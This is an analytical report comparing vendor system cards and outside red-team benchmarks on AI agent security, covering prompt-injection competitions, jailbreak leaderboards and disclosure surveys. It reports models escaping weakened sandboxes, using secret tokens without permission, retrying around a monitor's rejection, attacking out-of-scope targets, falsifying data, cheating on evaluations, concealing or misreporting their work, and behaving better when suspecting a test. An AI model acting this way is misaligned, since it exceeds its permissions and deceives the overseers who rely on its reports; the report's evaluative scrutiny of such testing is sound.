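PromptGuard stopped nearly every attack, but the agent finished only half as many tasks as it did with no defence. When the classifier discards a flagged document, the agent also loses the information the user needed. This problem doesn't show up in benign utility, because PromptGuard rarely interferes with clean content. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt someone's work could do so by planting text that triggers the classifier.

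Nor does the 0.24% hold for other attacks. PromptGuard let through 31.19% of a different type in the same study.

Agents completed 63 of 97 ordinary tasks with PIPETTE and 60 without it, a difference that supports concluding only that PIPETTE did no damage. Attackers that rewrote their injections up to about 250 times still hijacked up to 10% of the 40 tasks, depending on the model. Those tasks were unusually vulnerable because the researchers had picked ones that simple attacks could already break. But the attacker was a model with only 4 billion parameters, and a stronger one might do better. The largest model in the study has 27 billion parameters, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the vendors' flagship agents.

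Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* suggests that buyers ask vendors how many distinct techniques their testing covered and how often the hardened agent still finished its job. No vendor card discussed here gives both figures for prompt injection.

### Rule-breaking without an attacker

An agent can also break rules when no input is hostile, usually because following the rule would keep it from finishing the task. Vendors test for this by adding an obstacle to the task.

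Anthropic tested models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, that it had deliberately weakened. In most scenarios, the model could solve the task only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 21% for Mythos 5.1, 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

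The fall across the three Mythos versions is far too large to be chance, but Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by only about four scenarios. Giving up was the right response in most scenarios, so a model that gives up easily would do very well. Help Net Security's account doesn't include a completion rate for the scenarios with a legitimate solution. That rate would show whether Mythos 5.2 had become more careful or just less persistent.

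OpenAI ran several tests of this kind on Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it uses in its products. In one, Auto-review, a second model that screens risky commands in Codex, has just rejected a command. Sol tried to get round the rejection in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra in none. Another test begins with a warning from the work environment, such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI built both tests after it had finished training Astra, so Astra can't have learned them in advance.

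In a third test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier target in the surrounding infrastructure, which they did not have permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that infrastructure in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never attacked it.

The Astra card also includes a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) that shows how little that zero guarantees. AISI simulated hard cybersecurity exercises in which someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked outside targets, for instance by offering malicious code to open-source projects. It did so in only 2 of 500 runs when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, but an agent's user won't always think to state the relevant rule.

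OpenAI also tested its models in simulated email, messaging and sales applications, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Every task could be completed safely. Sol caused an unauthorised or harmful outcome in 18.8% of cases and Astra in 3.4%. With the default policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%, though Astra's rate of leaking data didn't improve (4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it). Alongside these rates, OpenAI doesn't report the share of tasks completed or how often the agent stopped to ask, so readers can't tell whether a low rate reflects an agent that asks too often to be practical, which would probably score well.

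### Admitting failure

Breaking a rule does less damage if the agent says so afterwards. OpenAI gave its models tasks that needed a search tool, switched the tool off, and counted how often the models didn't disclose this in their final answers. Sol failed to disclose it about ten times as often as Astra. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misreporting, Sol misreported its work about four times as often as Astra. OpenAI states these results in its text only as ratios, and a fourfold ratio could mean rates of 4% and 1%, or 80% and 20%.

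Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that AISI ran five leading models 475 times each, with no attacker involved. All five broke the rules of the task at least once, for example by looking up answers online or working around network restrictions. When AISI asked them about it, they named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. More capable models were no more likely to cheat, which AISI takes as a sign that training matters more than ability. AISI treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some cases.

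### Predicting misbehaviour from real work

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI tried to estimate how often it would break rules in ordinary use, which tests built around temptation don't show. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own employees' work in Codex, keeping each conversation unchanged up to the last turn and having both Astra and Sol produce a new final turn. A language model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor then graded each turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to.

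Astra received 34 flags at level 3 (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received any at level 4. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages, though nothing in the conversation gave it permission.

The difference between 34 and 73 is too large to be chance, and replaying the same tasks makes the comparison fair. The simulation was also fairly realistic. A judge model asked to pick the real transcript from a pair chose Astra's simulated one 42.6% of the time, and a rate of 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

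A bigger problem is that some of the drop in flags could come from Astra revealing less in its written reasoning. OpenAI used the monitor to judge both models' reasoning for misbehaviour, and it says elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. OpenAI also acknowledges that its employees' coding tasks may differ a lot from customers' requests.

### Comparing the denominators

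Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of its models rather than simulating it. It reports that Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to get into a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It describes the rate for Mythos 5 as comparable and gives a figure under 0.01% for Mythos 5.1.

Mythos 5 left its sandbox in 39% of scenarios in one test, but misbehaved in roughly 0.01% of completions or fewer in internal use. These figures are compatible because the first covers only situations that reward escape, while the second covers everything the model produced.

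| Result | Share of what |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, 39%; Mythos 5.2, 3.1% | Scenarios in a weakened sandbox, most with no legitimate solution |
| Sol, 64%; Astra, 19% | Runs that begin with a warning |
| Sol, 18.8%; Astra, 3.4% | Deliberately difficult office tasks, without the confirmation policy |
| Sol, 0.135%; Astra, 0.063% | Final turns of past coding tasks, level 3 flags only |
| Opus 5, under 0.01% | Monitored completions in internal use |

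The rates in the last two rows look closer than they are, because Anthropic reports violations per completion and OpenAI reports them per task. A completion is normally a single output from the model, and an agent can produce hundreds of them in one long task. If a task took 200 completions and each had a 0.01% chance of a violation, about 2% of tasks would contain at least one. Anthropic doesn't give the number of completions per task, so outsiders can't convert its rate to a per-task rate. OpenAI's rate covers only the last turn of each task, so it leaves out any violations earlier in the task.

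Both rates also include only what a monitor caught. An outside partner observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in a sandbox to read files beyond it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

### Models that suspect a test

A good result in any of these tests is less reassuring if the model behaved well because it thought it was being watched. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

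A model can suspect it is being tested without acting differently, so Anthropic also looks for signs in the model's internal workings that the suspicion influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts from an automated behaviour audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema fairly objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how the behaviour changed, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the 3.1% sandbox result slightly or disregard it.

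Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers currently believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

OpenAI has partly measured how suspicion of being tested affects the results. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test 9.6% of the time and Sol's 2.8%. When OpenAI removed every task where either model had expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol. Expressed suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

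That exception is becoming more important. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch an agent are weakening, some faster than expected.

In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But suspicion of being tested appeared in about half of Apollo's samples from Astra at maximum reasoning effort. Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and it believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

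A vendor shouldn't dismiss a bad result because the model thought it was in a test, but it should give less weight to a good result if the model suspected one. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines why that model tried to attack real people during an AISI test. In replications, the model frequently concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

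### What reaches the summary

System cards run to hundreds of pages, and most readers see only the opening summary. In the summary of the Astra card, OpenAI says that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. The summary leaves out flags at levels 1 and 2, which fell by 30%, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%. It also leaves out that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. Serious flags deserve the most prominence, but customers may also want to know that the monitor flagged about one in seven of Astra's tasks.

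OpenAI revised the alignment section six days after publication. It added a warning that finding no failures in a test does not show that a model is reliable elsewhere, and it removed a chart comparing how often the models reasoned about their graders. OpenAI says it removed the chart to reduce confusion. The change log records both edits.

Anthropic tried to catch this kind of problem before publication by having a Claude model check the draft Opus 5 card against internal records. Anthropic corrected the understated passage on confident claims, but the published summary still gives no figure for the "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

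## Attack tests run by outsiders

An outside tester can choose attacks that a vendor hasn't prepared for and publish the result even if it embarrasses the vendor. In practice, outsiders and vendors are not clearly separate. Much of the public evidence on hijacking comes from Gray Swan, whose attack program and benchmark also produce many of the figures in Anthropic's and OpenAI's system cards.

### The tests of 2025

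In 2025 Gray Swan held the Agent Red Teaming competition, which the older ART benchmark came from. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. They could attack as the user or plant instructions in content that the agent would read. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the competition, Zou put the attack success rate at 100%.

Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* gives much lower attack success rates. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on had the lowest, at 1.45% of chats, or 1,636 successful attacks, and GPT-4o's was 2.42%. These rates are compatible with the 100% figure, which evidently reflects the fact that participants eventually got every agent to break its rules, because the leaderboard divides successful attacks by all chats.

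Zou also reported that between 15% and 50% of attacks worked on other models. Testers can save attacks that transfer and reuse them on later models, which is how both of Gray Swan's benchmarks work.

The January 2025 test by the institute now called CAISI had already shown the weakness of this approach. New attacks raised the success rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%. The test was narrow, but the institute had no commercial interest in the result. CAISI later found that it was easier to trick DeepSeek's models than leading US models into sending phishing emails, running malware and giving away login credentials.

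In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Dziemian and colleagues cite this work as a reason to keep running new competitions.

The paper tests defences rather than finished agents, so it gives no rate for any vendor's product. But it means that a vendor reporting a rate near zero should show that the attacker could adapt to the defence. OpenAI's test of dots, in which GPT-Red kept rewriting a single email, meets this condition better than Anthropic's September test of auto mode, which used attacks developed against an older model. The vendor chose the attacker in both tests.

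### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena is the largest public test devoted to indirect injection. Over three weeks, 464 participants competing for $40,000 in prizes made about 272,000 attempts, and all 13 models proved vulnerable.

Dziemian and colleagues describe 41 scenarios. The agent uses tools, such as those of a shop or a smart home, in 18 scenarios, writes code in 15, and operates a screen in eight. Four scenarios served as a pilot, and the published rates cover the other 37.

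Each scenario starts partway through a conversation. The user has made an ordinary request, and the attacker controls one piece of the content the agent reads next. The agent then has one turn to respond, in which it can use several tools. In one scenario, the user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review. The attack succeeds if the assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user it posted the five-star one.

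In 32 of the scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final message to the user. Seven scenarios checked only the action and two only the message. Gray Swan says earlier research on indirect prompt injection had largely ignored concealment, although most users see only the agent's final message.

The rule makes sense for harms that an alert user could undo, such as a bad review. It works less well for irreversible harms. If the agent sends a password file to a stranger, telling the user afterwards doesn't undo the leak. The rate of harmful actions is a better measure for these cases, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was almost twice the published 8.5%.

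That 8.5% was the highest rate in the competition. The rate was 4.8% for Kimi K2, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5 models also had rates well below most of the others. Participants successfully attacked Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios, and DeepSeek V3.1, which could not read images, in all 29 that it could attempt.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score about 85% on a hard science test, yet attacks worked almost twice as often on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues found no statistically significant link between test score and attack success rate across the models, and conclude that the developer's training method matters more than capability.

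Attack success rates also varied by surface, at 4.82% of attempts for tool use, 3.13% for screens and 2.51% for coding. The coding scenarios used transcripts of real work, while in the other scenarios a language model simulated some of the tools. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that real transcripts look more like the data used in safety training. If so, the tool-use rate may partly reflect an artificial setting. Opus 4.5 was instead weaker on screens (1.1%) than with tools (0.6%). Anthropic later found a similar pattern in Fable 5.1, which was weakest on desktop tasks.

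The number of successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, even against the strongest models, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. However, the 50 most active participants did about 88% of the work, and a different 50 might have found other weaknesses.

The ranking is still fairly trustworthy because the website hid the models' names and effectively chose each participant's default model at random, and because most of the models were each attacked by 130 to 160 people.

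### What happened when attacks moved between models

After the competition, Gray Swan selected 2,679 successful attacks, at most nine per combination of model and scenario, and ran them on all 13 models and two others. The attacks worked 53% of the time on Qwen3 VL, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5.

This selection favours Opus 4.5. Only 44 of the attacks were developed against it, compared with 344 against Gemini 2.5 Pro, because so few attacks on Opus had succeeded. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the Claude and GPT models they were developed against, at least half worked again. So at least 22 of the roughly 67 successes against Opus came from the 44 attacks developed against it, and the other 2,635 attacks succeeded no more than about 1.7% of the time.

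A benchmark built this way contains the fewest attacks tailored to the models that were hardest to break. Anthropic and OpenAI now report scores on a later version, for which Gray Swan chose attacks that worked on several models. These attacks should be more general, but they were still developed against other models.

One participant wrote a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that together worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An attacker who finds such a method doesn't need to study each victim's setup closely, so Dziemian and colleagues call for defences that limit what an agent can do, in addition to better training.

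### Who shaped the competition

According to Dziemian and colleagues, Gray Swan hosted the competition, built the benchmark and wrote the paper. Anthropic, whose models did best, had proposed the competition and commented on its design. Meta helped to develop the scenarios. One passage credits OpenAI only with feedback on the paper, but another lists it and Amazon among the companies that collaborated on the scenarios.

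The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the event. The paper's authors include employees of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but nobody from Google, whose model did worst.

Any of these companies would have found it hard to steer participants towards a competitor's model, because participants couldn't see the models' names. The companies had more room to influence the results through the test's design. A developer that helps decide which scenarios are realistic can favour the kinds of task it has trained for, even without intending to cheat. The paper contains no evidence that this happened.

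The two government institutes commented on the scoring, the scenarios and the text. CAISI says it also contributed to the method of analysis. Both receive the full competition data, while each participating developer receives the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones. Sharing the attacks is a good way to get weaknesses fixed, but it also lets developers train on attacks similar to those in Gray Swan's later benchmarks, so their scores may improve more than their resistance to unfamiliar attacks.

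CAISI's post about the competition gives no rates by model. It says the models "differed sharply" without naming any of them, though it does name DeepSeek when mentioning a separate CAISI evaluation. Buyers can find the ranking in the paper.

### Cisco's test of long conversations

In the Arena, the attacker planted one instruction and the agent had one turn. Cisco, which sells network and AI security products, tested attacks over several turns. It sent 30,090 single prompts to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI and held 1,456 longer conversations with them, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

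In these attacks, the attacker talks to the model as its user and tries to obtain things like hate speech. SC Media calls this prompt injection, but in the terms used for agents it is misuse. The rates are therefore weak evidence of whether a planted email could hijack the same model.

Depending on the model, attacks using a single prompt succeeded 2.19% to 64.91% of the time, and attacks spread over a conversation succeeded 7.89% to 88.30% of the time. Cisco concludes that single-prompt results are a poor guide to real attacks, in which people rephrase a refused request and escalate gradually.

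Another possible reason for the difference is that a conversation gives the attacker more tries, 4.8 prompts on average. The third column below shows the rate we would expect if those tries were independent, calculated as 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the single-prompt rate and k is 4.8.

| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Expected from 4.8 tries | Conversations that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
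| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.1% | 86% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 62% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 12% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16% | 16.2% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 99% | 30.9% |

For Grok and Opus 4.6, the number of tries alone could account for nearly all of the increase. For GPT-5.4, conversations worked twice as often as expected, which suggests that the model is particularly vulnerable to gradual persuasion. This calculation is rough. Conversations worked much less often than single prompts on Amazon's Nova Micro, so the two sets of attacks can't have been equally difficult.

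If Cisco divided the conversations evenly, each model had about 97. The 95% Wilson interval is then roughly 10% to 25% for Opus 4.6 and 17% to 34% for GPT-5.4, so the test doesn't show which of the two resists conversations better. Reasoning had a much clearer effect on Grok, whose rate fell from 88.3% to 43.5% when it was turned on.

Cisco proposes that developers publish multi-turn rates for every release, broken down by attack strategy. It also wants them to hold back a model whose rate rises by more than three percentage points in the most vulnerable categories, and to review any model with a gap of more than 15 points between the two kinds of test. Eight of the 15 models exceeded that threshold.

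Fixed thresholds are a good idea because they stop a vendor from deciding afterwards what counts as failure, but these ones need work. A three-point change is well within the margin of error for 97 conversations, and a model that failed 60% of the time in both tests would show no gap.

A July 2026 test by the nonprofit FAR.AI also measured misuse. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes 1,500 attacks on each of four models, each combining publicly documented techniques. FAR.AI looked for "universal" jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of more than $14,200.

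Sol's perfect result here doesn't mean it resists every kind of attack, so safety shouldn't be treated as a single quality. Gray Swan's stored injections had a 27.0% chance of hijacking the same model within 15 attempts. Sol's perfect result also depends on the use of known techniques, since the model refused only 5.8% of the biology prompts in OpenAI's later jailbreak test.

### FrontierBreach

*FrontierBreach*, from the AI security company PromptArmor, also tests hijacking, with a focus on office work. PromptArmor took tasks from GDPval, a collection of realistic professional assignments, and added attacks based on those its researchers had found in real products. One task is to analyse a portfolio of bonds and recommend a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data and installing ransomware, and a program checks whether the attack worked.

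The ranking covers 22 models, all tested at medium effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before it acts. Across the first 21, attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases. Gemini 4 Carbon, added later, has the lowest rate at 2.4%, and Grok 4.5 has the highest at 91.4%.

PromptArmor publishes a 95% margin of error for every model, which Anthropic's injection tables lack. Much of the ranking is uncertain. GPT-6 Astra is third with 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 is fourth with 10.0%, but each has a margin of about four points, so their order could easily be reversed. The six models between 30.0% and 36.2% are effectively tied.

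All 22 rates match a whole number of successes out of 210, so each model was probably tested on 210 cases. The leaderboard also lists k = 5. If the 210 cases are 42 scenarios with five attempts at each, the attempts on one scenario are not independent and the true margins of error are wider. If they are 210 scenarios and a success means that any of five attempts worked, the margins are about right, but the rates are not comparable with single-attempt figures.

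PromptArmor calls FrontierBreach the only known benchmark whose attacks have had any success against Gemini 4 Carbon. That may have been true when PromptArmor wrote it, but Gray Swan has since published an attack success rate of 2.5% for the model.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan's figure comes from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website it launched on 1 December 2026. The site has 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports, and covers injection, chemical and biological misuse, and cheating by agents. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private to prevent their use in training data. Readers can download the results but can't check whether the questions are fair.

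The injection scores give the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which anyone can download and run, scored 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

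In Anthropic's September card, three months earlier, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% and the best model from any other company scored 9.2%. Google's newer models have closed that gap. Google's improvement since the Arena, where one of its models did worst, is large enough that buyers shouldn't rely on a vendor's reputation from even a year ago.

The tracker also measures reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task without being attacked. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, but Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google has the two best injection scores and one of the worst cheating scores, though for different models. Gemini 4 Neon, released in November, cheated in 8.0% of runs.

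Gray Swan lists a recent contest on the same site in which 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models from 16 to 27 November. Overall, 2.8% of the messages succeeded, ranging from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron. Gray Swan counts every message as an attempt, so if attackers needed several messages to succeed, these rates would be lower than the Arena's even if the models were equally vulnerable.

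### Outside and vendor results for the same models

A few models have results from PromptArmor, from Gray Swan's stored attacks and from an attacker the developer chose. The Gray Swan column combines the December tracker with scores that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September, which come from slightly different versions of the benchmark.

| Model | FrontierBreach | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | Attacker test published by the developer |
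|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | 2.5% | No comparable figure |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 2.3% | 34% of scenarios within 320 attempts |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | 8.5% | 0.21% of attempts |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | 4.8% | 90.93% of coding attempts |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 27.0% | 3.77% of attempts |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | 64.7% | No comparable figure |

The same models are clearly strong, and the same ones clearly weak, in both outside columns, although different companies wrote the attacks. That is better evidence than either ranking alone. Models with similar scores are ordered differently in the two columns, as the margins of error would suggest.

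The results in the last column are far less consistent, mostly because the attackers differed. Gray Swan trained the strongest version of Shade on the same scenarios it used to test Opus 5. PromptArmor's attacks had no such advantage. Google DeepMind's attacker was as capable as Argon and had up to 320 attempts, so it is unsurprising that the rate was higher than in the outside tests. In these two cases, Anthropic and Google published worse results than any outsider had found, which is a point in their favour.

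OpenAI's figures differ in the other direction. At 0.21% per attempt, at least one of five independent attempts against Astra would succeed about 1% of the time, but PromptArmor measured 7.6%. If PromptArmor's rate is per attempt, the gap is even wider. The office tasks may be harder to defend. The gap also fits Gray Swan's test, which suggested that Astra resists GPT-Red, which it was trained against, better than attackers it wasn't trained against.

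Anthropic's large lead on the stored attacks also disappears on FrontierBreach. In September, Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the stored attacks and Astra 8.5%, but PromptArmor found no clear difference between Astra and Fable 5.2 on FrontierBreach. The Claude version and the surface both changed, and PromptArmor ran every model at medium effort. Anthropic may also have learned more from Gray Swan's competitions than from other attacks. Ransomware scenarios may also trigger Fable's cybersecurity classifier, passing the request to the weaker Opus 4.8. The published results can't separate these possible causes.

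For older models, reported attack success rates can differ because the tests count different attempts. The Decoder reported that a single strong attack beat Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, while the success rate in the Arena was 0.5%. The first test used only attacks already known to work on some model, whereas the Arena counted everything participants tried, including their failed experiments.

Anthropic found no successful coding attacks on Opus 4.6 in 200 attempts per scenario, while Cisco's attacks succeeded in 16.2% of conversations. These results don't contradict each other because Cisco tested a different attack surface, in which users make harmful requests in a chat.

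### What the testers sell

Most of these testers have a commercial interest in the results. Cisco recommends protection outside the model, including monitoring and runtime guardrails, and sells such protection. PromptArmor offers services for managing risk from AI vendors. High attack success rates help both companies find customers. That is a reason to examine how they choose their attacks, but it doesn't make their measurements wrong.

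Gray Swan's position is more complicated because it sells both protection against attacks and evaluations for AI developers. In its launch announcement for the tracker, Gray Swan (2026) advertises automated testing, monitoring and runtime protection, and says leading AI labs are customers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". Gray Swan therefore benefits from alarming results in general but has reason not to embarrass any one customer.

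There are other ties. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes for an injection contest in October. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the tracker's 17 benchmarks. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, joined OpenAI's board in 2024.

Gray Swan also appears to evaluate its own work. On 2 December it added injection results for a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", and Cygnet is its name for models it has hardened. A good score for that version beside the original's 94.3% would be effective advertising for Gray Swan.

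Gray Swan has taken sensible precautions. It says it pays for the public tests itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. Its results show no obvious favouritism, since Nvidia's Nemotron did worst on injection. The commercial ties are more likely to affect which tests Gray Swan runs and publishes than the numbers in a given table.

CAISI, the UK institute and FAR.AI don't sell protection against attacks, so they avoid the most direct conflict of interest. But governments have their own interests, and a US agency that names only a Chinese developer's models as weak gives buyers an incomplete picture.

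### What a real outside check needs

A test is most useful to a buyer if it covers the product the buyer will get. None of these tests covers a finished agent with its permission settings and confirmation prompts. In the Arena, Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off the filters they normally run around their models, and Cisco tested base models. The results apply more closely to a company that builds its own agent on a vendor's API, and even more closely to one that downloads an open model. Kolter told reporters that such a company wants to know whether the model has reasonable protection built in.

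Access has improved a little. Kahn reports that the models on Gray Swan's public platform now run with guardrails. This makes the new contests more realistic, but a lower rate of successful attacks than in the Arena wouldn't show that the models themselves had improved.

The tester must also be free to publish. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, although they compete directly, each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. Testing a released model requires little help from the developer, but the developer controls access to unreleased models and versions without guardrails, and can attach conditions. Kahn describes private contests at Gray Swan in which vetted participants sign nondisclosure agreements. Gray Swan says its promise of editorial control covers its public tests but not its private work for labs.

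If developers decide which private results to cite, buyers will tend to see the flattering ones. A respected tester's name in a system card is therefore weak evidence by itself. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that Google's documents for Gemini 3 listed four outside testers, including the UK institute, but gave no attack success rate for any surface.

Finally, the tester should state exactly what the test covers. Dziemian and colleagues do this best. They give the number of attempts and the judging rules, disclose that the filters were off, and warn against treating the rates as measures of real-world security. PromptArmor states the effort setting and the margins of error. Gray Swan dates the charts in its tracker and logs changes, which matters because its injection benchmark is already on version 2.0.

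That statement should also include the time and effort spent on the test, as in Apollo Research's caveat about its three days with Astra. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. A contest with few successful attacks may therefore mean that the models have improved, or that the people who could have broken them didn't take part.

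## Surveys of what vendors disclose

Most outside tests cover models rather than finished agents, so a buyer choosing between agents depends largely on what vendors publish. Three groups of researchers have surveyed this material without attacking any agents. Their results show how much a buyer can find out about an agent but provide little evidence of how well it resists attack.

### How researchers compiled the AI Agent Index

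For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues collected 95 candidates by asking AI models with web search for important agents, then compared the list with other directories. To qualify, a product needed at least 10,000 searches, at least 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or took part in certain industry safety initiatives. It also had to be publicly available, usable without programming skills and suitable for general work, which ruled out legal assistants and coding-only tools.

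Thirty agents qualified. The criteria favour big companies, which have more staff to write safety documents, so smaller vendors may well publish even less.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in all. The fields include the company's legal form, the tools the agent can use, when it asks for approval and how the vendor tested it. The researchers used only public information, including documentation, papers and demos, and did not test the agents. Each researcher filled in particular fields for all 30 agents, which helps keep the standard consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. They settled discrepancies in only 37 fields.

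On 12 December 2025 the researchers sent the companies their draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. About 23% responded, and only four of 30 gave substantive comments. The holidays may have lowered the response rate. The researchers promised confidentiality, so readers can't tell which companies replied or what they corrected.

### What the researchers couldn't find

Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Eight fields per agent concern safety: guardrails, isolation from other systems, the risks the vendor evaluated, internal results, outside testing, benchmark performance, bug bounties and known incidents. Across all agents, 135 of the safety fields (56%) are empty, compared with about 8% of the rest.

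These counts come from the May 2026 revision of the paper. The University of Cambridge's February press release, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, gave a total of 198 blanks and slightly different rates by type of agent.

| Type of agent | Empty safety fields, May | Empty safety fields, February |
|---|---|---|
| Business platforms | 69 of 104 (66%) | 63% |
| Browser agents | 24 of 40 (60%) | 64% |
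| Chat applications | 42 of 96 (44%) | 43% |

The first two rows switched places between versions, which isn't surprising because two entries can move the browser rate by five percentage points. Chat applications had the fewest gaps in both versions.

The four agents with their own system cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. This count may be too high, because elsewhere in the paper Staufer and colleagues credit only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated card. They also fill the evaluation fields in their Claude Code entry with material from the card for Claude Opus 4.5, which is a model rather than an agent.

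The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information on outside testing for 23. They count outside testing as documented for three agents: Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. The remaining four presumably had an entry that fell short of a documented test. HubSpot's unpublished penetration test of Breeze could be one such entry.

By contrast, only five agents had no documented compliance standard. Vendors are evidently much more willing to publish certificates than test results. They also document little about hijacking, describing defences against prompt injection for seven agents. The gaps matter most for agents that work with little supervision. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* puts 13 agents at the highest levels of autonomy and finds safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of them.

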